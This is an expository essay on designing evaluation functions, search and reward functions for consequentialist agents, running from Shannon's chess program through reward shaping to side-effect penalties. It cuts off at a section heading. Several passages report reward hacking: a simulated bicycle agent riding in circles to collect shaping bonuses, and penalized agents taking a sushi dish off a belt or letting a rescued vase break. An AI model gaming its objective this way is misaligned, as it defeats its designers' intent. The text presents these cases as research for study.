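# Designing evaluation functions and search procedures for machine agents that reason about consequences

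## The parts of the agent and the chess program they come from

An agent that reasons about consequences predicts where each available action would lead, scores the predicted results and takes the action with the best prospect. The agent can be a robot, or a program that runs a warehouse or plays a board game. *Consequentialist cognition*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, calls this consequentialist reasoning. One of its examples is a chess program that searches far ahead and reasons this way only about the chessboard.

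Chess programs are the oldest and most fully developed agents of this kind. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2026) traces one architecture, a search function joined to an evaluation function, from the earliest computer chess to Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Plaat credits Alan Turing with proposing this architecture in a 1952 paper, but Shannon (1950) had already published a full design in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, describing both functions and how to join them. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories and the founder of information theory, thought the chess problem was perhaps of no practical importance in itself, but hoped that solving it would help solve more important ones, including translation and strategic decisions in simplified military operations. Chess was a good place to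 start partly because its rules sharply define both the permitted moves and the goal.

### One position and the words for it

Shannon's paper contains a very short game in which White picks legal moves at random. After three moves each, White has moved two pawns forward one square each and put a bishop on d2, in front of the queen. Black has a queen on f6 and a bishop on c5, both attacking the pawn on f2, next to White's king. White then moves a knight to c3, and Black's queen takes the pawn on f2, giving checkmate.

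A *state* describes the situation at one moment, and it must include whatever part of the past still affects what can happen next. In chess the state is the position. Shannon's definition of a position includes the arrangement of the pieces, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects the right to castle), the last move (because one kind of pawn capture is legal only immediately after the move that allows it), and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move (because fifty moves without either bring a draw). Players can also draw by repeating a position three times, but Shannon ignored that rule for simplicity, so his program didn't have to remember earlier positions.

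An *action* is anything the agent can do in a state. Here it is a legal move, and White has 29 of them. A *transition* is one step from a state, through an action, to the next state. For example, if White's knight goes from b1 to c3, the next state is the new position with Black to move. The agent's *transition model* gives the state that follows an action. In chess, the rules are an exact transition model. Other agents have to use a simulator, or a learned predictor that researchers call a world model. Since chess players often say "move" for a turn by each side, programmers use *ply* for one move by one player. The *branching factor* is the average number of actions available in a state, about 30 in chess.

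Two kinds of score are easy to confuse. The *objective* is the score for what ultimately counts, and in chess it is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It doesn't give our position a score, because the game is not over. The *evaluation function* estimates how well things will go from a state, and the agent uses it where it stops looking ahead. This estimate often includes a count of the pieces. If a designer mistook that count for the objective, the program would try to win pawns even when doing so let it be checkmated.

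*Search* is the procedure that explores possible futures and uses their scores to choose the present action. A *policy* is a rule or network that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. Shannon calls a policy a "strategy" and gives two deliberately bad examples: always play the first legal move on a numbered list, or pick a legal move at random. White uses the random policy in the sample game. Neither policy predicts anything, and some quite good policies do not either. Arbital gives the example of a program that has learned the video game Pong, which may have no model of what happens if it moves the paddle and may simply repeat behaviour that won before. An agent that searches also produces an action for every state, but it uses a forecast to work out each action when it has to choose.

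### Four requirements for a robot, and the chess subprograms that meet them

Gips (1991) described the same parts in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, a paper on what top-level instructions a free-ranging robot should have. He reviewed the main families of ethical theory, including deontological theories, which judge actions in themselves, and consequentialist theories, which judge actions by their results. He wrote that a robot reasoning along consequentialist lines could have ways to do four things: describe the situation, generate possible actions, predict the situation an action would bring about, and evaluate how good a situation is.

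Shannon had already specified all four parts for chess. His program has nine subprograms, T0 to T8, and a master program, T9, all working on a numerical description of the position.

| Requirement in Gips | Part of the design in Shannon | In the example position |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the situation | 64 numbers from −6 to +6, one for each square, and a further +1 or −1 for the side to move | The white pawn on f2 is 1, the black queen on f6 is −5, and the side to move is +1 |
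| Generate actions | T1 to T6 list the moves of each kind of piece; T7 collects them and discards the illegal ones | 29 legal moves |
| Predict the result | T0 makes a move and returns the new position | The 2 that stands for the knight disappears from b1 and appears on c3, and the side to move becomes −1 |
| Evaluate | T8 computes the evaluation function | −1.4, by the formula below |

The subprograms are simple. The one for bishops starts from the bishop's square and moves outward along a diagonal, listing each empty square as a possible move, until it reaches a piece or the edge of the board. If the piece belongs to the opponent, it lists that square too. It then repeats this for the other diagonals. T7 checks legality by having T0 make each listed move and then checking whether the mover's own king is in check, so the transition model is used to generate the actions as well as to predict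 their results.

T9 has no counterpart in Gips's list. His robot generates its possible actions, evaluates the situation each one causes and selects the best. He includes no procedure for looking further ahead and no step in which anyone else responds. Gips acknowledges that predicting effects in the world is extremely difficult, but he places the "ethical" component of the system in the evaluation function, a weighted sum of how well each person fares. That function both defines what is good and stands in for everything that happens after the robot acts, two jobs that are separate in chess.

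### Exact and approximate evaluation

Chess involves no chance once the players have drawn colours, and both players know every previous move. It follows, by a result Shannon took from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of games, that if both sides play correctly, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. An exact evaluation function would return +1, −1 or 0 respectively. A program with such a function would need almost no search. It would evaluate the position after each legal move and play a move with the highest value.

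Some games have an evaluation function that shows exactly which player will win with correct play. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from piles. The player about to move will lose against correct play if the pile sizes, written in binary one under another, have an even number of ones in every column. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 give 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move will lose.

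Nobody has found anything like this for chess as a whole. In *Computer Chess Programming as told by C.E. Shannon in the year 1950*, a university lecture on Shannon's paper with present-day comments, Hsu (2025) notes that programmers have built complete tables for endings with up to seven pieces on the board. The seven-piece tables required a supercomputer and roughly 150 terabytes. Beyond such endings, the exact values remain out of reach. According to *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026), a Hindustan Times column on a world championship match, chess is still unsolved, although the great majority of games between top programs end in draws, which is some evidence that the starting position is a draw.

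Shannon therefore turned to approximate evaluation, which good human players do all the time. He took the maxims of chess teaching, such as the relative worth of the pieces and the weakness of certain pawn formations, and added them up:

f(P) = 200 ΔK + 9 ΔQ + 5 ΔR + 3 (ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5 (ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1 ΔM + …

On the left, P is the position. On the right, Δ means White's number minus Black's, so ΔQ is +1 when White has one more queen than Black. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, and D, S and I for doubled, backward and isolated pawns. M is mobility, which Shannon suggested measuring as the number of legal moves. To account for checkmate, the king is worth 200, more than the other terms could add up to, so no gain elsewhere can make up for losing it. Shannon described the coefficients 0.5 and 0.1 as rough estimates and thought the weights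 should be determined by experiment.

In the example position, both sides still have all their pieces, so the material terms cancel. Neither side has a weak pawn of the three kinds. White has 29 legal moves, and Black would have 43 if it were Black's turn, because Black's queen is out in the open and White's is boxed in. The formula gives 0.1 × (29 − 43) = −1.4, a disadvantage for White of about a pawn and a half. This is a reasonable estimate of the general situation, but it does not account for Black's threat of mate on the next move.

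Shannon intended this division of labour between evaluation and search. He wrote in an appendix that the evaluation function should cover advantages that last longer than the lines of play the program calculates. He left forks, discovered checks and other violent tactics out of the formula because the program can account for them better by examining specific moves.

The exact evaluation function also has only three values, for a win, a draw and a loss, while the approximate one has a more or less continuous range. To a player who never errs, being a queen ahead in a won position is worth no more than being a pawn ahead. For players who do err, an extra queen makes the win easy, while an extra pawn may leave it very difficult. These players need the approximate score because, unlike the exact value, it reflects how easy a win is likely to be.

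### Minimax

The simplest way to use f is to look one ply ahead. Let M₁, M₂ and so on be the legal moves, and let MᵢP be the position after playing Mᵢ in P. The program computes f(MᵢP) for every move and plays the one with the highest value. Gips's robot uses this procedure. The example shows its weakness. Moving the knight to c3 raises White's move count from 29 to 30 and leaves Black's at 43, so the score improves from −1.4 to −1.3, but one ply later White is checkmated and the score is about −200.

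Shannon's remedy was to include the reply. Black, he assumed, will choose the answer that makes f as small as possible, and Black chooses after seeing White's move. White should therefore pick the move for which this smallest value is largest:

max over i of [ min over j of f(MᵢⱼMᵢP) ]

where Mᵢⱼ is Black's j-th possible answer to White's i-th move. Programmers call this rule *minimax*: choose the action whose worst outcome, over the opponent's replies, is best.

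Shannon illustrated minimax with a small tree. White has three possible moves and Black has three possible replies to each, which makes nine final positions, each scored by the evaluation function f. The lowest score that can follow White's first move is +1, compared with −7 for the second and −6 for the third, so White plays the first. Higher scores elsewhere in the tree don't affect the choice, because Black chooses the reply and can avoid them.

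The calculation extends to any depth by alternating the two operations, and Hsu writes it as a pair of functions that call each other. Let F be the value of a position with the program to move, and G the value with the opponent to move. Where the search stops, both equal f. Everywhere else, F is the largest G among the positions one ply later, and G is the smallest F among the positions one ply later. The program scores the positions where the search stops first, then works back to the current position. The depth at which scoring starts is the *horizon*. T9 does this without storing the tree. It tries one line at a time, compares the result with the best so far, and keeps the better of the two. Shannon estimated that about 3,000 bits of memory would be enough for a search three moves deep.

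Minimax includes an *opponent model*, an assumption about how another agent chooses. It assumes that Black wants exactly what White does not want and measures this with White's own f. In chess, the two players do want opposite outcomes, but almost no real opponent uses White's f. This does less harm than one might expect, because if the scores at the horizon are right, White gets the computed value or better whatever Black replies. Minimax is more vulnerable to errors in the scores, since an error in f at the horizon can carry back through the search and affect the move White plays.

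### Why the search has to stop, and two ways of stopping it

With unlimited time, the program would need no estimate. It could follow every line to the end of the game, score each ending by the objective and work backwards. Shannon used simple arithmetic to argue that this is impractical. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 moves by each side, which gives 1,000 to the power of 40, or 10¹²⁰, lines of play from the starting position. Shannon wrote that a machine working through a million of them per second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years for its first move, though the division actually gives about 10¹⁰⁶. Hsu estimates that present hardware with very many processors is some 10⁸ times faster, which is still far too slow. A dictionary listing the right move for every position would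 need around 10⁴³ entries by Shannon's estimate.

The figure of 10¹²⁰ counts whole games, so it doesn't prove that chess can never be solved. A proof that White can force a win needs only one good move for White in each position, along with every possible reply by Black, which makes a far smaller tree. Checkers, a smaller game, was solved in 2007. But a chess program that has to move within minutes still has to stop its search before the end of the game.

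Shannon described two search strategies. A *type A* strategy examines every line of play to the same fixed depth and applies the evaluation function f to the positions reached. A *type B* strategy examines only some lines and follows each to a sensible stopping point.

He thought type A would be slow and weak. Three moves by each side produce about 10⁹ positions, and evaluating them at one microsecond each would take more than 16 minutes per move. Worse, a fixed depth can cut a line off mid-exchange. Suppose White answers the mate threat in our position by blocking the queen's path to f2 with a knight on f3. Black's queen can take that knight. A search that stops there counts White a knight down and marks a sound defence as a blunder, even though White can then capture the queen with a pawn.

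Human masters work differently. Shannon cited an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked masters to think aloud over a position. In the case Shannon reproduced, the master looked at sixteen lines of play, from one to nine plies deep, and considered 44 positions in all.

Type B imitates this with two extra functions. The first, g(P), determines whether a position is still unsettled, for instance because a piece is under attack by a less valuable one. The program follows each line until the position is quiet, but for at least two moves and at most about ten. The second, h(P, M), rates whether move M is worth exploring in position P. Checks, captures and attacks get high ratings, quiet moves get low ones, and the rating a move needs rises as the line gets longer. Shannon saw that a crude h could reject good moves before the search examined their consequences, because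 a move that seems to give a piece away is often very strong.

That danger mattered a good deal. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B was the more popular approach until the 1970s, when faster machines and more efficient exhaustive search made type A programs stronger. Most programs today are closer to type A, with some of type B's selectivity added. Shannon was right that a program should not treat all lines alike, but he was too hopeful about how well anyone could specify in advance which ones to skip.

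### The chess conditions

The architecture has outlived nearly every detail of the 1950 design. Stockfish, the open-source program that has dominated recent engine championships and reached version 19 in September 2026, still searches and still evaluates, though a neural network trained on hundreds of billions of positions now does the work of Shannon's hand-written sum. The combination does so well in chess because chess is unusually kind to it. Seven features of the game, the *chess conditions*, make evaluation plus search work there. Most decisions outside board games lack several of them, and the later choices in designing an agent arise from dropping these conditions:

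1. The rules are exact and known, so the program can predict the result of any move without error.
2. Everything that matters is visible to both players.
3. There is one opponent, whose aims are exactly opposed to the program's own.
4. The legal actions in any position make a short list.
5. The game comes to a definite end, and nobody disputes what that end is worth.
6. Only the end counts, so a win is worth the same whatever path led to it.
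7. How a player decides does not change what others offer it or trust it with, since the rules allow it the same moves whatever its opponent thinks of its character.

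## Deciding what to score: outcomes, states and transitions

The rules of chess define the objective, but outside board games the designer has to choose one. That choice includes whether to score only the final outcome, every state the agent passes through, or every transition between states.

### The robot and the vase

A robot has to deliver a parcel. It scores 10 points for the delivery and loses 1 point for each step because other jobs are waiting. The careful route takes 4 steps. The short route takes 2, but on the second step the robot knocks over a vase. Staff replace the vase before the end of the shift, so the building ends the day in the same state whichever route the robot took.

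If the designer scores only the final state, both routes earn 10 and the robot has no reason to prefer either. The step penalties, which are already scores on transitions, reduce the careful route's total to 6 and the short route's to 8, so the robot takes the short route and breaks the vase. Changing the value of the final state can't help, since both routes lead to it. Adding a penalty of 5 to the transition in which the vase breaks reduces the short route's total to 3, so the robot takes the careful route. Any penalty above 2 would have been enough.

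A designer who scores every state could penalize the robot for each step during which the vase is broken. The total penalty would then depend on how fast the staff work, and it would be the same if a visitor had knocked the vase over. A score on transitions, usually written R(s, a, s′), depends on the state before, the action and the state after. It can penalize the robot once, when the vase breaks, and only if the robot's action caused it. State and outcome scores are special cases of R. A state score ignores s and a, and an outcome score is zero until the last transition.

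To compare whole courses of action, the agent adds up the scores, usually with a discount:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A γ below 1 keeps the total G finite in tasks that never end, provided the scores are bounded. Where chance plays a part, the agent maximises the expected value of G. The choice of γ is part of the objective, though designers often treat it as a technical setting. The totals above used γ = 1. With γ = 0.9 and the charge of 5, the careful route still wins, scoring 3.9 against 2.6. With γ = 0.75 and the same charge, it scores 1.5 against 2.0, so the robot breaks the vase. The careful route loses because its delivery comes two steps later and is discounted more.

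Researchers who give machines explicit values disagree about where to attach them. Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, attach values to the facts that hold in a state. They contrast this with an older approach in which a transition promotes or demotes a value, and object that the older approach cannot represent that the agent already has enough, as when one beer may promote happiness but eight will not. The objection holds for a score that depends only on the direction of change. It has less force against R(s, a, s′), which can score the eighth beer differently from the first because s includes the previous seven.

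### Guiding the agent without changing the task

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from rewards by trial and error. If the only reward is at the goal, the agent may wander for a long time before reaching it. Designers therefore add bonuses for progress, which is called reward shaping, but a poorly chosen bonus can change which policy is best.

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give a small example with four positions in a row and a goal at the end. Each move along the row has a reward of −1, and entering the goal has a reward of 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A step forward now has a reward of 2 and a step back has a reward of −1, so going forward and back gives a total of 1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth forever collects more reward than one that finishes. Klassen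 quotes Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who had this problem in 1998 with a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away, and it rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The cure is to charge for moving away exactly what the agent earned for moving closer. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher the nearer the state is to the goal. The bonus is then

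F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding this bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks. A short proof consists of adding up the bonuses along a path. Over three steps the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't affect the starting state. In an endless task, the first term approaches zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer has to set Φ to zero in the final states. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this is because each transition subtracts the potential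 added by the previous one, and no transition follows the last state to subtract its potential. Under these conditions, every course of action gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

In Klassen's row of positions, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 give a step forward a score of 2 and a step back a score of −4. A round trip therefore scores −2, the same as without a bonus.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. In the vase example, suppose the designer records the harm as a potential, −5 while the vase is in pieces and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, the robot loses 5 when the vase breaks and gets 5 back when the staff replace it, so the short route is worth 8 again and the robot takes it. A penalty meant to change the robot's choice has to be part of the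 objective itself, and repairing the damage must not cancel it.

By the same algebra, an agent that searches T steps ahead with shaped rewards and no evaluation function ranks its plans by their plain rewards plus γᵀΦ(s_T). It would rank them the same way with plain rewards and Φ as the evaluation function at the horizon. A designer can therefore add knowledge about promising states to the rewards without changing the objective, as long as it is added as differences in potential. The ideal potential is the true optimal value of each state, which a designer usually has to estimate, often by learning.

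The theorem covers which policy is best, but not how quickly or safely an agent finds it. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents with a limited view to cross small grids, some with a wall and some with a strip of lava. In 20 runs, they rewarded every reduction in straight-line distance to the goal without penalizing moves away from it, and none of the agents learned the task. By their calculation, stepping back and forth between two cells forever was worth about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal. When they used the same distances in potential form, with the same limited view, final success averaged 97% on the wall grids and 61% on the lava grids.

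Potential-based shaping also had a side effect. With straight-line distance as the potential, 53% of early training episodes on the lava grids ended in the lava, compared with 23% without shaping. The other potentials were negative, but lava, as a final state, had a potential of zero. Stepping into it halfway along the path therefore gave a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12. The bonuses for a whole episode add up to the same total whether it ends in lava or at the goal, so entering the lava is never the best policy, but an agent that is still learning responds to the bonus for each step. With a potential based on the shortest path around the obstacles, the agent learned faster than without shaping, and only 29% of its early episodes ended in lava.

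Some designers now have language models write the reward function. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that these rewards have no such guarantee, because they need not take the potential-based form. It also points out that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or delay completion.

### Tasks that no score on single steps can express

Scoring transitions is a general approach, but it cannot capture every task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies Markov rewards, which depend only on the current transition. It considers three ways of stating a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each way, it proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

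Suppose an agent's state is its position on a grid and its task is "always move in the same direction". The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward makes these four better than all the others. If always-left and always-up are both optimal, then left and up are both optimal moves in every cell, so a policy that goes left in some cells and up in others is optimal too. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact condition. A set of policies can be the full set of optimal ones only if the designer could have defined it by listing the permitted actions for each state separately. By the same reasoning, no Markov reward makes it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

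Abel and colleagues tested how often these cases arise by drawing random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checking whether any reward could express each set. In nearly every setting they tried, no reward could express some of the sets, and the number of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found a reasonably fast algorithm, based on linear programming, that takes a known, finite environment and a task and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. A task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments and still have no single reward that works in all of them.

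This limit matters when the designer wants to leave the choice of direction open, or cares how the agent ranks the policies it doesn't follow. A designer who would be happy with any one of the four directions can reward moving left and ignore the other three.

Adding history to the state removes many of these obstacles. If the grid state also records the direction of the agent's first move, the designer can penalize each later move in a different direction by 1, which makes all four policies optimal but not mixtures of them. Shannon's definition of a chess position similarly includes whether the king has moved. In a grid example from Klassen's slides, the agent must collect numbered flags in order, so the state includes the flags collected so far. Adding history also increases the number of states, each of which needs its own predictions and value. Recording the first direction multiplies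 the number of grid states by up to five, and recording which of ten errands are done, if the agent may do them in any order, multiplies it by 1,024.

### Adding up the interests of many people

The vase penalty represented a loss to someone. When an action affects several people, the designer needs a way to combine its effects on each of them. Gips uses the weighted sum Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ measures how well person i fares and wᵢ is that person's weight. Suppose a robot can spend an hour either giving three people benefits of 9, 9 and 0 or giving each of them 5. With equal weights, which is the utilitarian choice, the first option scores higher, 18 to 15.

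Gips listed other weightings. An egoist gives itself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, an altruist gives itself 0 and everyone else a positive weight, and most people probably give more weight to those they know. A designer can give more weight to people who are currently worse off, to answer the complaint that equal weights can sacrifice an unlucky few. If the third person is badly off and has a weight of 2, the second way wins by 20 to 18. This weighting depends on how people were doing before the robot acted, so it scores the transition and not just the resulting state. Leaving someone out is the same as giving them a weight of zero, and Gips also asked who counts as a person, including foetuses, whales and robots among the doubtful cases.

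In *Ethical Machines* (1982), the statistician I. J. Good suggested drawing these judgements from existing literature instead. He described a machine that would infer one or more consistent ethical systems from that literature and work out their consequences, so the designer would not have to write the weights by hand. But if the literature supports several consistent systems, someone still has to choose among them.

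In *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023) score each path a car could take by the risk it imposes on every road user, defined as the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm. Their cost function combines total risk with terms for the worst-off person, inequality between people, and responsibility for the danger. They also set a maximum acceptable risk as a limit separate from the cost function.

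Suppose one path gives a cyclist a risk of 6 and a driver a risk of 1, and another gives each of them 4. A car that minimises total risk takes the first path, which scores 7 rather than 8. If the car adds the difference between the two people's risks, the first path scores 12 and the second still scores 8, so it takes the second. How much room the cyclist gets therefore depends on the weight the designer gives to equality, which can't be derived from traffic measurements.

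Gips himself raised the main objection to all such sums. He saw a tremendous problem in predicting pleasure, happiness or well-being in a way that lets us add or even compare them between people. In the example of the three people, measuring the third person's benefits in units a third as large turns the 5 into 15, and the second way then wins by 25 to 18, even though that person benefits no more than before.

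One reply is that the designer often doesn't need an exact measurement. In the example, the second way wins whenever the third person's weight is above 1.6, so the designer only has to judge whether it is. The designer can also replace well-being with something narrower. Geisslinger and colleagues use physical harm, which engineers can estimate from accident data, though this leaves out everything else people care about on a road.

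A theoretical reply comes from the economist John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Suppose that individuals and a person judging on society's behalf all rank gambles consistently by expected utility, and that the judge is indifferent between two gambles whenever all the individuals are. Harsanyi showed that the judge's score must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' scores. This is a good argument for the form of Gips's formula, but it doesn't supply the weights, so we still need a way to compare one person's units with another's.

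### Penalties, constraints and strict priorities

A penalty of 5 means that a large enough benefit can outweigh breaking the vase. Some designers would rather forbid breaking it, and others would give protecting vases strict priority over making deliveries. The three approaches agree in the original example but differ when circumstances change. In the table, the robot can also stay where it is, for a total of 0.

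| Situation | Penalty of 5 per vase | Hard constraint: never break a vase | Strict priority: fewest expected breakages, then the best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes open | Careful route, 6 against 3 | Careful route | Careful route |
| Careful route closed | Short route, 3 against 0 | Stays put | Stays put |
| Short route breaks the vase with a 1% chance | Short route, 7.95 against 6 | Careful route | Careful route |
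| Every action breaks at least one vase | Whichever total is highest | No permitted action | Fewest vases, then the best total |

The penalty is the most flexible, but it depends on getting the number right. A search procedure that finds a gain of 6 from breaking the vase will break it, and over-optimising a flawed score is a failure in its own right. The constraint needs no number but can rule out the task itself. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of making an omelette. A rule against doing anything irreversible protects the vase but also forbids breaking the eggs, even when the task is to make an omelette.

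Constraints are harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, draw on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argued that forbidding every action with some chance of breaking a rule would be far too restrictive. The usual remedy is to apply the constraint only when the probability of a violation is above a threshold, say 1%. Kolker and colleagues note that the right threshold is open to debate, and that letting it rise with the expected benefit would soon turn the rule into an elaborate form of utilitarianism. A threshold on each action also doesn't limit the risk that builds up over many actions. A robot that takes 100 independent risks of 0.9% each never exceeds the 1% limit, but has about a 60% chance of at least one violation.

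Kolker and colleagues combine constraints with priorities. Their framework lists forbidden states that no benefit can outweigh, and separately divides utility into ranked classes, where any benefit in a higher class counts for more than any benefit in a lower one. Their example is a choice between an apple and a coin toss for a holiday in Hawaii. Even a thousand apples would not necessarily be a better deal than the coin toss. Ranked classes let the designer express this without comparing a unit in one class with a unit in another, which partly answers the objection about measurement.

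Under strict priorities, the top class can determine nearly every decision, because lower classes matter only when the higher ones tie, and with real probabilities they almost never tie exactly. If one route has a 0.001% lower chance of breaking a vase, the robot must take it even if the parcel arrives a week late.

A large enough penalty can work as a strict priority only when chance plays no part, as with the king's value of 200 in Shannon's chess formula. With chance involved, a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing 200 points lowers the expected score by only 0.2, so an agent that maximizes expected score would accept that risk to gain anything worth more than a fifth of a pawn.

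### Charging for side effects nobody listed

A designer can put a charge on the vase only after thinking of the vase. Buildings contain thousands of things a robot could damage, and Krakovna and colleagues wanted a general penalty that would cover them without a list. At each step the agent receives

r(s, a) − β d(s′; b)

where r is the reward for the task, b is a baseline state used for comparison, d measures how far the new state s′ deviates from the baseline, and β sets the size of the penalty. A moderate β should outweigh the small gain from walking through the vase but not the large gain from making the omelette.

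The simplest measure of deviation is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. It has an obvious fault. Once the agent has done one irreversible thing, the penalty is at its maximum, and breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability* looks at every state instead:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s′; x), 0)

The sum runs over all states x in the set S. R(b; x) measures how easily the agent could reach x from the baseline, and R(s′; x) measures how easily it could reach x from its current state. In the simplest version, each is 1 if the agent can reach x and 0 if it cannot. Suppose there are 100 states, all reachable from the baseline. Pushing a box into a corner makes 40 of them unreachable and pushing it aside makes 5 unreachable, so the penalties are 0.40 and 0.05. The cruder measure would give a penalty of 1 in both cases if neither push could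 be fully undone.

*Attainable utility* replaces the states with a set of other reward functions. For each one, it compares how much the agent could earn from the baseline and from the current state, then averages the absolute differences. It therefore penalises gains in ability as well as losses, whereas relative reachability counts only losses. The other reward functions need not describe anything people care about. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that in simple environments, agents that preserved their ability to earn randomly chosen rewards avoided side effects while still doing their main task.

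The choice of baseline matters a great deal, and the natural choices create bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized even for changes that would have happened without it. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a small sushi restaurant in which a belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent with this baseline has a reason to take the dish off the belt.

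Comparing the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had never acted solves that problem but creates another. In a second environment, a vase on a belt is about to fall off the end, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, the agent receives a penalty at every step after the rescue for the vase being intact. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, so it collects the reward and then lets the vase break.

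A third baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced it to remove the incentive to undo a rescue, since the agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change. On its own, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the new baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project both states forward, assuming the agent does nothing more, and compare the two futures. With this correction, relative reachability and attainable utility both avoided the bad incentives in the researchers' test environments, which were tiny grids. They did not claim to have found every way a penalty could go wrong.

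A general side-effect penalty can miss the delivery robot's breaking of a vase. If the transition model includes the staff who replace broken vases, every state with an intact vase is still reachable after the breakage, and the simplest form of relative reachability gives a penalty of zero. This kind of penalty protects the robot's options, which other people's work can restore, so the designer still needs an explicit penalty for breaking vases.

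### Whether duties can become scores

So far the scores have stood for harms and benefits. Many people also think an agent should keep its promises and tell the truth for reasons other than the consequences. Gips contrasted the utilitarian view, which treats such rules as shortcuts for calculating consequences, with the view that some acts are wrong in themselves. Philosophers call the attempt to rewrite duties as rankings of outcomes *consequentializing*.

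Transition scores seem to make the rewriting easy, because a penalty on every transition in which this robot tells a lie applies whatever happens afterwards. Kolker and colleagues report that Hansson defines consequences broadly enough to include agency and intentions, so a description of what follows from a lie also includes who told it and why. In *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007), the philosopher Douglas Portmore defends this kind of rewriting. He argues that if each agent ranks outcomes from its own position, a theory can keep the attractive idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best available outcome and still match the ordinary verdicts about lying and promising.

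Critics reply that a ranking built to match moral verdicts doesn't explain them, since somebody has to decide that lying is wrong before adding a penalty for it. This objection is serious for a philosopher but less so for a designer, who only needs the robot to behave correctly. It does mean, however, that the score can't settle a hard case that the designer hasn't already settled.

Campbell Brown makes a more technical objection in *Consequentialize This* (2011), arguing that some moral theories cannot be treated this way. Some allow dilemmas in which every available action is wrong, but a score over a finite list of actions always has a highest value, so it always marks at least one action as best.

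Results about Markov rewards also apply to some duties. A score on single steps can't capture a duty to treat all applicants by the same rule, whichever rule that is, because the duty has the same structure as "always move in the same direction". The score can capture it only if the state records how the agent treated earlier applicants. A duty to choose between two patients by lot can't be captured either, for the same reason as in rock, paper and scissors, but the designer can easily fix this by making "draw lots" an action and penalizing the alternatives.

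The most important difficulty for an agent that searches is that adding up penalties lets it accept one penalty to avoid larger ones. Suppose each lie carries a penalty of 5, and one lie now would save the robot from telling two later. With little discounting, the total is −5 for lying now and close to −10 for refusing, so the robot lies. Most defenders of a duty not to lie would say that the duty forbids this lie even if it prevents more lies later. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because it multiplies both totals by the same factor. The designer could count only the lie the robot is about to tell, but then the objective changes at every step, and the robot may make plans that it later refuses to carry out.

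Some duties can be traded off against other considerations. Gips describes the philosopher W. D. Ross's prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger consideration overrides them, and a penalty on transitions represents these fairly well. A filter on the current action is a better fit for duties that do not give way. Wyner and colleagues built one into a planning program. It removes any action that would bring about a fact that conflicts with the agent's values, but the agent may leave such a fact in place if it was already there. Many duties similarly distinguish between causing a harm and failing to prevent one. The number of lies or vases later in the plan also does not affect what the filter permits now. However, the filter works like a fixed rule, so it does not account for cases its author did not foresee.

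## Estimating the value of states where the search stops

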